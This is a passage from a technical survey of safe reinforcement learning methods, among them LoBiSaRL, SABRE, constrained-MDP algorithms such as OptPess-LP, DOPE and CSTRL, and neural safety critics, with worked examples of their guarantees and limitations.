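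If an action passes at the first step, the agent has a safe plan for the whole episode: take that action, then follow the reference policy. In the 50-step example, the agent can find such a plan before it has learned anything. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, list LoBiSaRL among the methods that rely on a known safe policy.

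That is nearly right for the starting state but not for every state. Amani and colleagues need a known safe action in every state, whereas LoBiSaRL's reference policy may be dangerous one metre from a wall if the agent starts far enough away and cannot drift there before the episode ends. The known safe policy in Shi and colleagues' method likewise covers only the states it can reach. Shi and colleagues describe this region by listing its states and transitions, while LoBiSaRL limits how far the agent can move.

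In return, the designer has to know how fast the features can change, how far the state can move under the reference policy, how much further a departure from that policy can move it, and how safe the reference action is at the start. If repeated trials were the only evidence for the last of these, it would take about 8,900 trials without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the starting safety value is at least 8.

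If no action passes at the first step, the theorem gives no guarantee and the algorithm does not specify what to do. The designer could shorten the episode, accept a higher risk or collect labels in advance. The method therefore assumes a cautious policy, a safe start and known limits on change, instead of a policy that is safe everywhere. This assumption is weaker, but whenever the agent can start, it still starts with a safe plan.

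### Can the filter become empty later?

If the agent uses only the Lipschitz bound, some action always passes after the first step. Following the reference policy adds nothing to the total departure, as the simplified filter shows, so if the previous action passed, the reference action will pass at the current step.

This can fail once the agent uses the data bound. Suppose the 50-step agent has followed the reference policy exactly for 19 steps. At step 20, in a familiar state, an action with a departure of 0.4 has a safety value of at least 7.9 according to the data bound. The filter subtracts 0.30 for drift and 0.60 for the departure, which leaves 7.0, above the threshold of 6.88. The agent takes the action and enters an unfamiliar state, where the data bound for every action is only 5. The Lipschitz bound for the reference action is 8 − 0.21 − 1.0 = 6.79, which is also too low, so no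 action passes the filter.

The reference action is still safe enough, however. The certificate from step 20 was calculated on the assumption that the agent would follow the reference policy afterwards, and entering an unfamiliar state does not invalidate it. The printed filter does not use this certificate because it recalculates both bounds at every step. A simple fix is for the agent to carry its previous bound forward, subtract the most that safety can have fallen in one step, and use the result as a third lower bound. In the example, this gives 7.9 − 0.01 − 0.6 = 7.29 for the reference action, and subtracting 0.29 for the remaining drift leaves 7.0, as before. Alternatively, the agent can follow the reference policy whenever no action passes the filter, provided that an action passed earlier in the episode.

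Under the paper's assumptions, safe actions will exist at every later step (Corollary 1). But the agent also has to identify one, and the filter as written does not guarantee that it can.

### What yes-or-no labels can teach

The data bound is the only part of LoBiSaRL that lets the agent become less conservative with experience, and it is harder to justify than the Lipschitz bound. Wachi and colleagues take it from Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), whose *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* studies problems such as choosing news articles that users will click on. The original theorem requires the labels to be independent given the features, and the agent to have enough data in every direction of the feature space. LoBiSaRL's version leaves out both conditions.

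An agent that chooses its actions in response to earlier labels can violate the first condition. Li and colleagues note this about their own algorithm, UCB-GLM, and use a different radius for it, which grows with the number of features and the amount of data. With 64 features and a million labels, this radius is about three times as large. UCB-GLM satisfies the second condition by acting at random at first, which a safe agent cannot do. Li and colleagues mention regularisation, a mild pull of the estimated weights towards zero, as an alternative.

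Regularisation would also solve a problem that arises when every label so far is "safe". In that case, if the features include a constant term, no finite weights maximise the likelihood, because larger weights can always make the observed labels slightly more probable. An agent that never does anything unsafe therefore needs either regularisation or unsafe examples provided by someone else to compute the estimate on which its data bound depends.

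Even with mixed labels, the bound narrows very slowly. The confidence multiplier β is proportional to 1/ξ, where ξ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve in the relevant range. The curve is almost flat at high safety values, so a large change in the safety value hardly affects the labels. About one action in 3,000 is unsafe at a value of 8, and about one in 1,100 at a value of 7.

The assumptions limit the features to length 1 and the weights to length √m, so a safety value of 8 requires at least 64 features. Then ξ is at most 0.00012, and β is at least about 24,600 with the standard noise constant for yes-or-no data and Δ = 5%. Even if all earlier labels came from the action in question, the agent would need about 2.4 billion of them to reduce the confidence radius to 0.5. Simple counting would achieve the same precision for that one action with tens of thousands of labels, so the number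 is this large mostly because the theorem is loose.

Some of the difficulty is inherent in binary feedback. The required number of labels is proportional to 1/ξ², so each additional unit of safety value multiplies it by about 7. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), which studies agents that learn rewards from yes-or-no labels on parts of an episode, proves a lower bound showing that an exponential dependence is unavoidable. Its setting has no safety constraint, but its labels also come from a logistic curve. An agent with a strict safety target that uses the radius from the theorem would therefore rely on the Lipschitz bound for a very long time.

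### The test on random grids

Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL on 100 random 20-by-20 grids. The agent starts in a corner, far from the most rewarding region, and has 50 steps. It can move up, down, left or right, and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. It receives 10 labelled samples at the start. The table gives reward relative to an agent that ignores safety.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
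|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Reward only, no safety constraint | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Linear safety model | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Logistic model, per-step constraint | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

The comparison with the per-step agent is the most informative because both agents use a logistic model, but only LoBiSaRL accounts for later steps. Looking ahead eliminated an average of 3.3 unsafe actions and reduced reward by about 12% relative to the per-step agent. Wachi and colleagues describe LoBiSaRL as often too conservative but consider the loss acceptable where safety is critical. The linear agent, based on the method of Amani and colleagues, was at a disadvantage because its model was wrong for the safety labels, which followed a logistic curve.

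LoBiSaRL's average and standard deviation for unsafe actions are both 0.0, so it took none on any of the 100 maps. At 95% confidence, this result is compatible with an accident on up to about 3% of such maps, which meets the worked example's 95% target. The test does not show what happens if the model is wrong, because the designers generated the safety function to fit the model.

The method's theory also fits a grid poorly. With only four moves, the agent cannot depart slightly from the reference policy, because moving right instead of left is a departure of fixed size. If the reference policy can move one square per step, the drift term has to allow for 49 squares of movement, although opposite corners of the map are only 38 moves apart. To leave its starting corner, the agent would need either a safety function that changes very gradually or a data bound much narrower than the theorem's.

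The paper contains no regret bound. The 24% gap between the reward-only agent and LoBiSaRL does not measure regret, because it combines the effect of the constraint with the effect of not yet knowing what is safe.

### Asking an oracle instead: SABRE

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2023) presents SABRE, an algorithm that can learn about a dangerous action without taking it. Between episodes, SABRE can query a safety oracle, usually a person, for a yes-or-no label on any action in any state the agent has already visited. LoBiSaRL only receives a label for the action it has just taken.

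The main example in LoBiSaRL is a cleaning robot that should not roll down the stairs. Suppose the robot moves in steps of 10 cm and has safely reached a point 50 cm from the edge. After the episode, it asks the owner about moving forward from there, and the owner labels the move safe. In the next episode, it goes to 40 cm and afterward asks again. When it asks about moving forward from 10 cm, the owner labels the move unsafe, and the robot never makes it.

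To avoid asking about every state, SABRE starts with a class of possible safety functions that must include the true one. Labels rule out the functions that contradict them. If the remaining functions disagree about whether an action is safe, its safety is still unknown. The algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. Find the policies that are safe under every remaining function.
2. Among these, look for one that is likely to reach states where the functions disagree.
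3. Follow it for a batch of episodes, then ask the oracle about the disputed actions in the states visited.

In each round, the algorithm keeps the set of permitted policies fixed for several batches, then enlarges it. After h rounds, it has enough information about the first h actions of any safe policy, except in rarely visited states, so an episode of H steps takes H rounds. It then looks for the permitted policy with the highest real reward. The planning can use any reinforcement learning algorithm with suitable guarantees and can handle unknown, random transitions.

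If its assumptions hold, SABRE avoids all unsafe actions with certainty rather than high probability. It can guarantee this because the oracle makes no mistakes and each state-action pair is either always safe or always unsafe. Such a guarantee would be impossible in LoBiSaRL's model, where every action has some chance of harm. One wrong answer from the oracle could remove the true safety function from SABRE's list and invalidate the certificate. Bennett and colleagues consider it a major limitation that safety depends on the true function being in the class.

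SABRE also requires a policy known to take a safe action in every state. Bennett and colleagues suggest standing still, ending the episode early or handing control to an expert. Standing still is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, but none of these options would help the car one metre from the wall. Where such a policy exists, the agent can check each action without predicting how safety will decline later, because it will always have a safe way to continue.

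SABRE uses little of the oracle's time. The bound on the number of episodes needed to get within ε of the best safe policy grows at least in proportion to H⁴/ε, but the number of labels grows only with H² log(1/ε), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants for the complexity of the problem. Halving ε at least doubles the bound on episodes but adds only a fixed number of labels.

In a small simulation, the agent could choose between a rewarding path where it learned slowly about safety and a less rewarding one where it learned quickly. SABRE took the less rewarding path for most of its 7,000 episodes, with negative returns, then switched to a nearly optimal policy. It took no unsafe actions and queried labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. An unconstrained agent reached a similar final reward sooner but took many unsafe actions.

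Both methods need someone or something that can tell safe from unsafe. Pflueger and Everett use a simulator instead and assume that an agent can never leave an unsafe state. Before the robot acts, their algorithm simulates the action and searches for a way back to the current state. If it finds one, the new state must be safe too. In a test with 300,000 random trajectories among obstacles, the algorithm never accepted an unsafe action, although it rejected many safe ones. The method requires no labels, but it does require a simulator that reproduces the robot's dynamics, and it treats those dynamics as deterministic.

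## Finding a safe policy at the price of bounded violation (2021 to 2026)

SABRE, like most of the methods above, needs a policy already known to be safe. Without one, the agent has to find a safe policy by trying policies that may be unsafe, so it cannot rule out violations. But under a budget constraint, it can keep the total violation below a fixed amount no matter how long it learns.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) covers learning both with and without a safe policy given in advance. The agent acts for K episodes of H steps. Each step brings a reward and a cost between 0 and 1, and the expected total cost of an episode must be at most τ. The agent must learn the rewards, costs and transition probabilities. A policy is strictly safe if its expected cost c_0 is below τ, and m = τ − c_0 is its safety margin.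 An agent that knows such a policy and its cost can, with high probability, obey the limit in every episode. If it knows only that a policy with cost c_0 exists, it may break the limit, but the total violation has a bound that does not grow with K.

In these results, a violation is the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. A policy that sometimes crashes can therefore have zero violation if its expected cost stays within the limit.

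### Planning with occupancy measures

An agent with a budget cannot choose its actions one state at a time, because what it can afford in one state depends on what it spends in the others. It therefore plans with an occupancy measure, q_h(s, a), which is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so the planning problem is a linear programme:

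maximise Σ q_h(s, a) r(s, a), subject to Σ q_h(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ τ

The probabilities must also be consistent with the dynamics. They cannot be negative, they must match the starting state, and the probability of being in a state at step h + 1 must equal the probability of arriving there from step h:

Σ_a q_{h+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} q_h(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

Once the agent has the solution, it takes action a in state s with probability q_h(s, a) / Σ_{a′} q_h(s, a′). The best policy is often random. Suppose a delivery robot has a clear route, with a reward of 2 and 0.2 expected slips, and a shortcut over a wet floor, with a reward of 10 and 1 expected slip. The limit is 0.6 expected slips per episode. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, the expected number of slips is 0.2 + 0.8p, so p can be at most 0.5, and the highest expected reward is 6. If the robot always had to take the same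 route, it could only take the clear one, for a reward of 2.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A learning agent has only estimates to put into the linear programme. Liu and colleagues' first algorithm, OptPess-LP, raises the estimated cost of every action by a penalty and the estimated reward by a bonus. Both are multiples of the confidence radius β = √(Z/N), where N is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state at that step, and Z is a logarithmic factor. The cost penalty is

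(1 + H|S|) β, where |S| is the number of states.

The 1 covers the error in the cost itself, and the other term covers errors in the dynamics. Each of the |S| transition probabilities may be wrong by β, and each error can change the cost of the remaining steps by up to H times its size.

The penalty keeps the agent safe by shrinking the set of permitted policies. If the robot's estimates are exactly right and both routes carry the same penalty u, the constraint becomes 0.2 + 0.8p + u ≤ 0.6.

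| Penalty u | Largest permitted share of the shortcut | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 37.5% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 12.5% | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 2 |
| More than 0.4 | no policy passes | 2, from the known route |

A penalty of 0.1 reduces the robot's reward by one unit per episode, and halving the penalty requires four times as much data. If the clear route had a cost of 0.5 instead of 0.2, a penalty of 0.1 would rule out the shortcut completely.

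The best safe policy may therefore be missing from the permitted set, and Liu and colleagues enlarge the reward bonus to compensate, as Amani and colleagues did for per-step constraints. The bonus is β multiplied by

1 + |S|H + 4H(1 + |S|H)/m

With ten states and ten steps, this multiplier is 4,141 at a margin of 1 and 40,501 at a margin of 0.1, while the multiplier of the cost penalty is 101 at both margins.

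### Starting from a known safe policy

At first the penalties are so large that even the known safe policy seems to exceed the limit. OptPess-LP still follows it, because that policy's true cost is known. Once the pessimistic estimate of that cost falls below (τ + c_0)/2, halfway between the true cost and the limit, the agent solves the linear programme and follows the solution. In the example the halfway point is 0.4 slips, so the robot switches when u falls below 0.2.

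The known policy may never visit the places the agent needs to learn about, but following it reduces the penalties along its own path, which frees part of the budget for unfamiliar actions. Suppose the pessimistic cost of the clear route has fallen to 0.3 and the untried shortcut still has a pessimistic cost of 10. The robot may then take the shortcut in about 3% of episodes, since 0.3 × 0.97 + 10 × 0.03 is just below the budget of 0.6. The guarantee averages over the robot's random choice of route, so the actual cost in those few episodes could be far above the budget.

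Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (*DOPE*, 2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept using its known policy for very long periods, which they attribute to its strong pessimism. Their algorithm, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), keeps the cost penalty and the reward bonus but adds optimism about the dynamics. DOPE plans with whichever plausible model allows the highest optimistic reward within the pessimistic budget, whereas OptPess-LP plans with the estimated transition function. DOPE's occupancy measure also includes the next state, which keeps the choice of model within a linear programme.

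Optimism about the dynamics could be dangerous, since the planner may choose a model in which costly states are improbable. The cost penalty prevents this danger because it is at least as large as the amount by which the chosen model underestimates expected cost. The optimism therefore affects where the agent explores without weakening its guarantee. It also lowers the regret bound by a factor of √|S|, which is ten for a problem with 100 states.

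Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on two small problems, averaging over 20 runs. In one, the agent moves around a circle of three states or stays put, and staying put uses 1 unit of the budget. An episode has six steps and a budget of 3, and the known policy uses a fifth of the budget, so the margin is 2.4. In the other, a wireless station tries to keep a media buffer from running empty while limiting its use of a fast, expensive service. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the budget, but DOPE stopped using its known policy much earlier and had lower regret. An optimistic algorithm without the cost penalty learned quickly but violated the constraint.

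The theory gives the same ranking. Ignoring constants and logarithms, DOPE follows its known policy for |S|²|A|H⁴/m² episodes, where |A| is the number of actions. For the circle, this is about 4,050 episodes, compared with about 29,000 for OptPess-LP.

### When a safe policy is only known to exist

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, starts without a safe policy. It still has to know c_0, the cost that some safe policy achieves. Instead of restricting the agent to a permitted set, it charges a price λ for cost and adjusts the price after every episode:

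1. Find the policy with the highest optimistic reward minus a multiple of λ times its estimated cost. This estimate is optimistic too, so the agent is willing to try unfamiliar actions.
2. Follow the policy for one episode and update the estimates.
3. Change λ by the estimated cost plus a safety term ε_k minus τ, but never let it fall below zero.

The term ε_k is the only pessimistic element. It tightens the budget from τ to τ − ε_k and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the episode number. In early episodes, ε_k is so large that no policy can meet the tightened budget. The Lagrange multiplier therefore rises in each of these episodes and pushes the agent towards policies that use less of the budget, but the agent may exceed the true budget in the meantime.

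The errors in the cost estimates and the final value of λ together add an excess to the total violation that can grow in proportion to √K. Liu and colleagues choose safety terms whose sum, ε_1 + … + ε_K, also grows in proportion to √K and is large enough to offset this excess. The total violation therefore stays within a bound that depends on the size of the problem and on the margin, but not on K.

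The bound therefore applies to a net total, in which episodes below the budget compensate for episodes above it. If the robot exceeds its budget by 0.3 slips in each of 100 episodes and stays 0.3 below it in each of the next 100, the net violation is zero. A bound on the net total doesn't imply that violations ever stop. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024), Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues object that such cancellation is unreasonable in many applications, because avoiding a collision today doesn't undo yesterday's crash. They count only the excesses, which add up to 30 slips in the robot example.

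### A separate phase to find the safe policy

In Stradi and colleagues' method, the agent first looks for a strictly safe policy, ignoring reward, and then uses it as its known baseline. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents with several objectives, such as speed and low energy use.

With several objectives there is usually no single best policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy improves one objective without worsening another. Li and colleagues require this only in comparison with safe policies, and they point out that the agent cannot find such policies by taking the unconstrained Pareto optimal ones and deleting those that are unsafe. A policy may be the best safe compromise even though an unsafe policy beats it on every objective. Their algorithm, CSTRL, takes a weight for each objective and looks for the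 safe policy that makes the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible, where a shortfall is the distance from the best value any safe policy could achieve on that objective. (It uses a smooth approximation of the largest shortfall.)

If the agent knows a strictly safe policy with cost γ, CSTRL obeys the budget from the first episode. It chooses a promising policy by optimistic estimates and computes a pessimistic bound w on its cost. If w exceeds τ, the agent follows the known policy instead with probability

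ψ = (w − τ)/(w − γ)

which brings the pessimistic expected cost to exactly τ. For the delivery robot with w = 1.4, ψ is two thirds. If the robot knows nothing about a ten-step policy, w is 10 and ψ is 96%. CSTRL can therefore try new policies from the first episode, although rarely, while OptPess-LP has to wait. With high probability, every policy it executes during learning has zero violation, and so does the policy it returns. A second version explores before anyone has chosen the weights and can later compute a safe policy for any weights from the same data.

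If the agent knows the safe policy but not its cost, it can follow that policy until the margin is clear from the observed costs. This involves no violation but can take a long time. With ten steps per episode, a margin of 0.4, a million episodes in total and 95% confidence, Li and colleagues' bound is about 91,000 episodes, and halving the margin quadruples that number.

If the agent doesn't know a safe policy either, it begins with an estimation phase.

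1. One learning algorithm chooses a policy for each episode and tries to reduce a weighted sum of the constraints' costs.
2. Another algorithm sets the weights and moves weight towards the constraint with the least slack, meaning the limit minus the observed cost.
3. The agent adds up the slack of each constraint over all episodes so far. It stops when even the smallest total exceeds a threshold that grows roughly in proportion to √t, where t is the number of episodes.
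4. Its new baseline is to pick one of the policies from this phase at random at the start of each episode.

The baseline may include policies that are unsafe on their own. For example, if half of them have an expected cost of 0.9 and half have an expected cost of 0.1, choosing one uniformly at random gives an expected cost of 0.5, which respects a budget of 0.6. The threshold makes it very unlikely that the slack was due to luck. The agent also computes a cautious estimate of the baseline's margin, then runs CSTRL with the baseline and this estimate. With high probability, it commits no further violation.

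Let ρ be the largest margin that any policy can achieve (with several constraints, the largest margin it can achieve on all of them at once). An agent that followed this policy from the start would accumulate slack of about ρt. The two learning algorithms fall short of this by at most some B√t, because their average error shrinks as they learn. If the threshold is b√t, the agent can stop once

ρt − B√t ≥ b√t, which means t ≥ (B + b)²/ρ²

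The length of the phase is therefore set by the difficulty of the learning problem, through B and b, and by the margin. With n budget constraints, Li and colleagues' bound is of the order

(H⁴|S|²|A| + nH²)/ρ²

ignoring logarithmic factors. (Stradi and colleagues had proved a bound proportional to 1/ρ⁴ for their version.) In the circle of three states, an agent that always moves has zero cost, so ρ is 3, and the formula gives about 2,600 episodes. With a budget of only 0.3 it would give about 260,000.

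The length of the phase doesn't depend on how many episodes follow it, and no episode can exceed its budget by more than H. The total violation is therefore at most H times that length, or about 15,600 in the three-state example with its original budget.

### What a small margin costs

With a small margin, the agent loses reward both while it waits to explore and after it starts. The confidence radii shrink in proportion to 1/√k, so the agent needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/m² before the penalties fit inside the margin. After that, if the penalty on the best safe policy is ε, the agent can offset it by following the known policy in a share ε/m of episodes, because the known policy stays at least m below the limit. The reward in an episode is at most H, so the expected loss is at most Hε/m per episode. Over K episodes, the total loss grows in proportion to √K/m.

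*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) presents DOPE+, a variant of DOPE whose regret bound depends less on episode length. DOPE+ also had lower regret than DOPE in a simulation of 200,000 episodes. The table shows the proved regret bounds without constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with K.

| Algorithm | Known at the start | Violation | Regret |
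|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | a safe policy and its cost | none | H³√(\|S\|³\|A\|K)/m |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | the cost of some safe policy | bounded net total | H³√(\|S\|³\|A\|K)/m |
| DOPE | a safe policy and its cost | none | H³\|S\|√(\|A\|K)/m |
| DOPE+ | a safe policy and its cost | none | H^2.5\|S\|√(\|A\|K)/m |

Li and colleagues bound the shortfall of the final policy instead of regret. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, but its main term contains (H/m)², so halving the margin m can quadruple the bound.

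These bounds are worst cases and can be misleading about a particular problem. When Bura and colleagues gave DOPE a known policy closer to the limit, the smaller margin raised the bound, but the measured regret fell slightly, probably because a less cautious policy earns more reward while the agent is still following it.

Some dependence on the margin is unavoidable. Shi and colleagues' lower bound for per-step constraints left open whether the loss from a small margin must keep growing with K. Stradi and colleagues prove that it must under a budget constraint when rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. In this setting, any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √K has regret of at least order √K/ρ in some problems.

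This lower bound depends on ρ, the largest margin available, whereas the upper bounds in the table depend on m, which may be much smaller. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) closes this gap for changing rewards. Its algorithm, MA-OPS, starts from a known policy with a small margin m and searches for one with a large margin, without any violation. With high probability, it finds a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 within a number of episodes proportional to 1/(mρ), and uses it as the new baseline. The regret is then of the order √K/ρ + 1/(mρ), and Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence. A small starting margin therefore increases only the second term, which does not grow with K. With m = 0.1, ρ = 2 and a million episodes, the bound is 505, compared with 10,000 for a bound of √K/m, ignoring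 all other factors.

The margin matters even if the agent may violate the constraint freely while it learns. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the number of episodes an agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best. This number is on the order of |S||A|H³/ε² if the final policy may exceed the budget by ε, and larger by a factor of H²/ρ² if the policy may not exceed the budget at all. With H = 10 steps, that factor is 100 for a margin ρ of 1 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.1.

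### When a bounded total is no comfort

A constant bound on violation suits harms that add up and that someone can repair or pay for. Bura and colleagues mention the average power a wireless system radiates and how often an autonomous vehicle brakes. If a vehicle brakes too often during its first few thousand trips and never again, its passengers suffer limited discomfort.

The same bound is useless if one violation is fatal. Suppose a crash ends the episode and has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.05. During the estimation phase, the agent may follow a policy that crashes every time, exceeding the budget by 0.95 per episode. A phase of 2,600 episodes could then include 2,600 crashes without contradicting the theorem. The theory assumes that each episode starts afresh, whatever happened in the last one, but a robot that cannot survive a crash may never reach the safe part of its training,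 because the violations come at the beginning.

A better algorithm could shorten the phase but not remove the risk. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can combine sublinear regret with safety in every episode, even in problems with a single state. The heaven-or-hell problem has the same difficulty, since the agent must choose before it has any evidence.

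A designer can sometimes move the estimation phase to a place where violations do no harm, such as a simulator or a padded test hall. The agent then enters the real world with a baseline policy and an estimate of its margin. Both are valid only if the real costs and transition probabilities match those in the test setting, or are close enough for the margin to absorb the difference. Otherwise, the agent may treat an unsafe policy as its safe baseline.

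## Predicting danger with neural networks (2021 to 2026)

The algorithms for budget constraints count how often the agent has taken each action in each state. A walking robot cannot keep such counts, because its joint angles and speeds never repeat exactly. It can instead use a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that also gives estimates for situations absent from its training data. The methods below start without a safe policy and use neural networks to predict failure. In the earliest of these methods, the agent learns what to avoid partly by failing.

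### A critic that overestimates danger

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent's only safety information is a signal that it has failed, and failure ends the episode. A policy network proposes actions, and a safety critic network estimates the probability Q(s, a) that the agent will fail later if it takes action a in state s.

After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards a target. The target is 1 if the agent has just failed, and otherwise it is based on the critic's estimate for the next state. High estimates therefore spread backwards from a failure to the actions that led to it, and the critic can learn to give high estimates in irrecoverable states that nobody has labelled.

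A network can be badly wrong about unfamiliar actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore add a term that raises the estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. If the critic were a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, one full update would give

Q(s, a) = target + α [ π(a)/β(a) − 1 ]

where π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses a in this state, β(a) is the share of a in the data for this state, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, an action that the policy chooses 30% of the time but that makes up 20% of the data has its estimate raised by 0.25.

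The correction can also lower the risk estimate. If the policy chooses an action 10% of the time and that action makes up 20% of the data, its estimate falls by 0.25. The correction is never negative when averaged over the policy's choices, so the critic is pessimistic on average, but it may still underestimate the risk of a particular action.

To act, the agent does the following.

1. It draws an action from the policy and accepts it if Q(s, a) is at most a threshold ε.
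2. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times.
3. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

The threshold is ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F), where χ is the tolerated probability of failure per episode, F is the failure rate in the previous batch of episodes, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and F = 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the agent failed in 3% or more of the episodes in that batch, the threshold is zero or negative, so no action with a positive estimate can pass. The agent then takes whichever of its 100 sampled actions has the lowest estimated danger, which may still be very dangerous.

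### What the bound on failures assumes

Each policy update also has to keep the new policy close to the old one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + e − b/(1 − γ) + γ A √(2D)/(1 − γ)²

- e is the error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks with more data.
- b is the average amount by which the critic overestimates danger.
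- D limits how much the policy may change in one update, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
- A is the largest average change in risk, in any state, from choosing one action by the new policy and then returning to the old one.

The bound shows that smaller policy changes and a more pessimistic critic reduce the risk, but it doesn't give a useful number. The experiments used γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, and the only limit on A available from the proof in advance is 2. With these values, the last term is about 2,800, although a probability cannot exceed 1. To cancel this term, the critic would have to overestimate danger by 28 on average, which is impossible because its estimates are capped at 1.

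The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes has passed the threshold, which is not true when the agent falls back on the least bad of 100 draws. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore fails early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. Under the same assumptions, they also prove that if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, total failures grow at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so quadrupling the training would at most double the bound on failures.

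### A penalty that no reward can repay

A critic trained only on failure signals can't learn to predict failures until its training data includes some. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, avoid part of this problem by having an engineer list the unsafe states, such as every position in which a robot has fallen over. The agent isn't told which actions lead to these states, or which other states make them unavoidable, so it learns a model of the dynamics and simulates a few steps ahead.

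Their theory assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that an irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within H* steps, whatever the agent does. In the simulation, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a penalty of C at every step. C must be large enough that every trajectory that reaches an unsafe state has a lower return than every safe trajectory.

Let rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After an unsafe action, the agent can collect at most r_max for H* steps before it starts paying C, so the discounted value of that action is at most

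[ r_max (1 − γ^H*) − C γ^H* ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and earn at least r_min at every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to have the higher value if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and H* is 10. The agent can collect up to 9.56 in discounted reward before failing. The formula requires C to be above 0.106. A penalty of 0.106 at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6 at the moment of failure. Discounted over the ten steps before failure, that penalty also comes to 9.56, so any larger penalty outweighs the rewards.

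| Longest delay before failure (steps) | Most the agent can collect first | Required single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| 29 | 25.3 | 33.8 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 173 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 15,120 |

The penalty has to grow rapidly with the delay because discounting reduces the weight of a distant failure. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues found that raising the penalty, C, reduced violations but slowed learning of the task.

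### Looking far enough ahead

The simulation must also run long enough to reach the failure. Suppose the car that approaches a wall at 100 km/h and needs 39 metres to stop is simulated in steps of a tenth of a second. A ten-step simulation covers one second, in which the car travels 23 metres under full braking. If the car is 30 metres from the wall, a crash is already certain, but a simulation of full braking ends before it happens. To detect every irrecoverable state at this speed, the agent has to look 29 steps ahead, which is how long the car takes to stop.

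Underestimating the delay also makes the penalty too small. If the penalty is set at 10.6 for a ten-step delay but the real delay is 29 steps, a reckless driver could collect rewards worth 25.3 and incur a discounted penalty of only 7.9.

The simulation can't be very long, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction and errors accumulate. Thomas and colleagues combine a short simulation with a value network that estimates the rewards after its last step. This network can account for some of the danger beyond that step, but only if other simulations have started closer to it.

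Their theorem also requires that the set of predicted next states contain the true one and that the algorithm value each action by its worst prediction. It therefore doesn't cover SMBPO, the algorithm they tested, which averages the predictions of several networks because planning for the worst prediction worked less well and probably hampered exploration.

### The untested extension to random outcomes

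With random outcomes, almost any action carries some risk, so Thomas and colleagues replace the division into recoverable and irrecoverable with a threshold p. An action is p-irrecoverable if the agent will fail with probability at least p even under the best later policy, and p-safe otherwise. They assume that after a p-irrecoverable action, the agent fails within H steps with probability at least q, whatever it does. Comparing the best case for such an action with the worst case for a p-safe one gives the main condition on the penalty:

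C > [ r_max (1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p) r_min ] / (qγ^H − p)

Thomas and colleagues did not test this extension, and the printed formula does not work. It requires qγ^H to be greater than p, but they note that q can't exceed p. The denominator is therefore negative, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no positive penalty satisfies the inequality from which they derived the formula. The threshold causes the problem. If p is 5%, an action with a risk of 4.999% counts as safe and one with a risk of 5.001% as irrecoverable. However large the penalty, two actions can be so close in risk that a difference in reward outweighs it.

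The argument works if there is a gap in failure probability between safe actions and all others. Suppose safe actions lead to failure with a probability below 1%, and all others lead to failure within ten steps with a probability of at least 50%. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C must then be above about 1.24. This is equivalent to a single penalty of 124, about 12 times the deterministic penalty. There is no such gap for a robot on an icy slope, where risk rises gradually with the angle.

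### Results from the early 2020s

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their critic on five simulated tasks, including steering a car past traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, and walking on four legs. They report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better final reward. A stricter limit χ reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with χ = 0, the agents failed quite a few times, mostly early in training.

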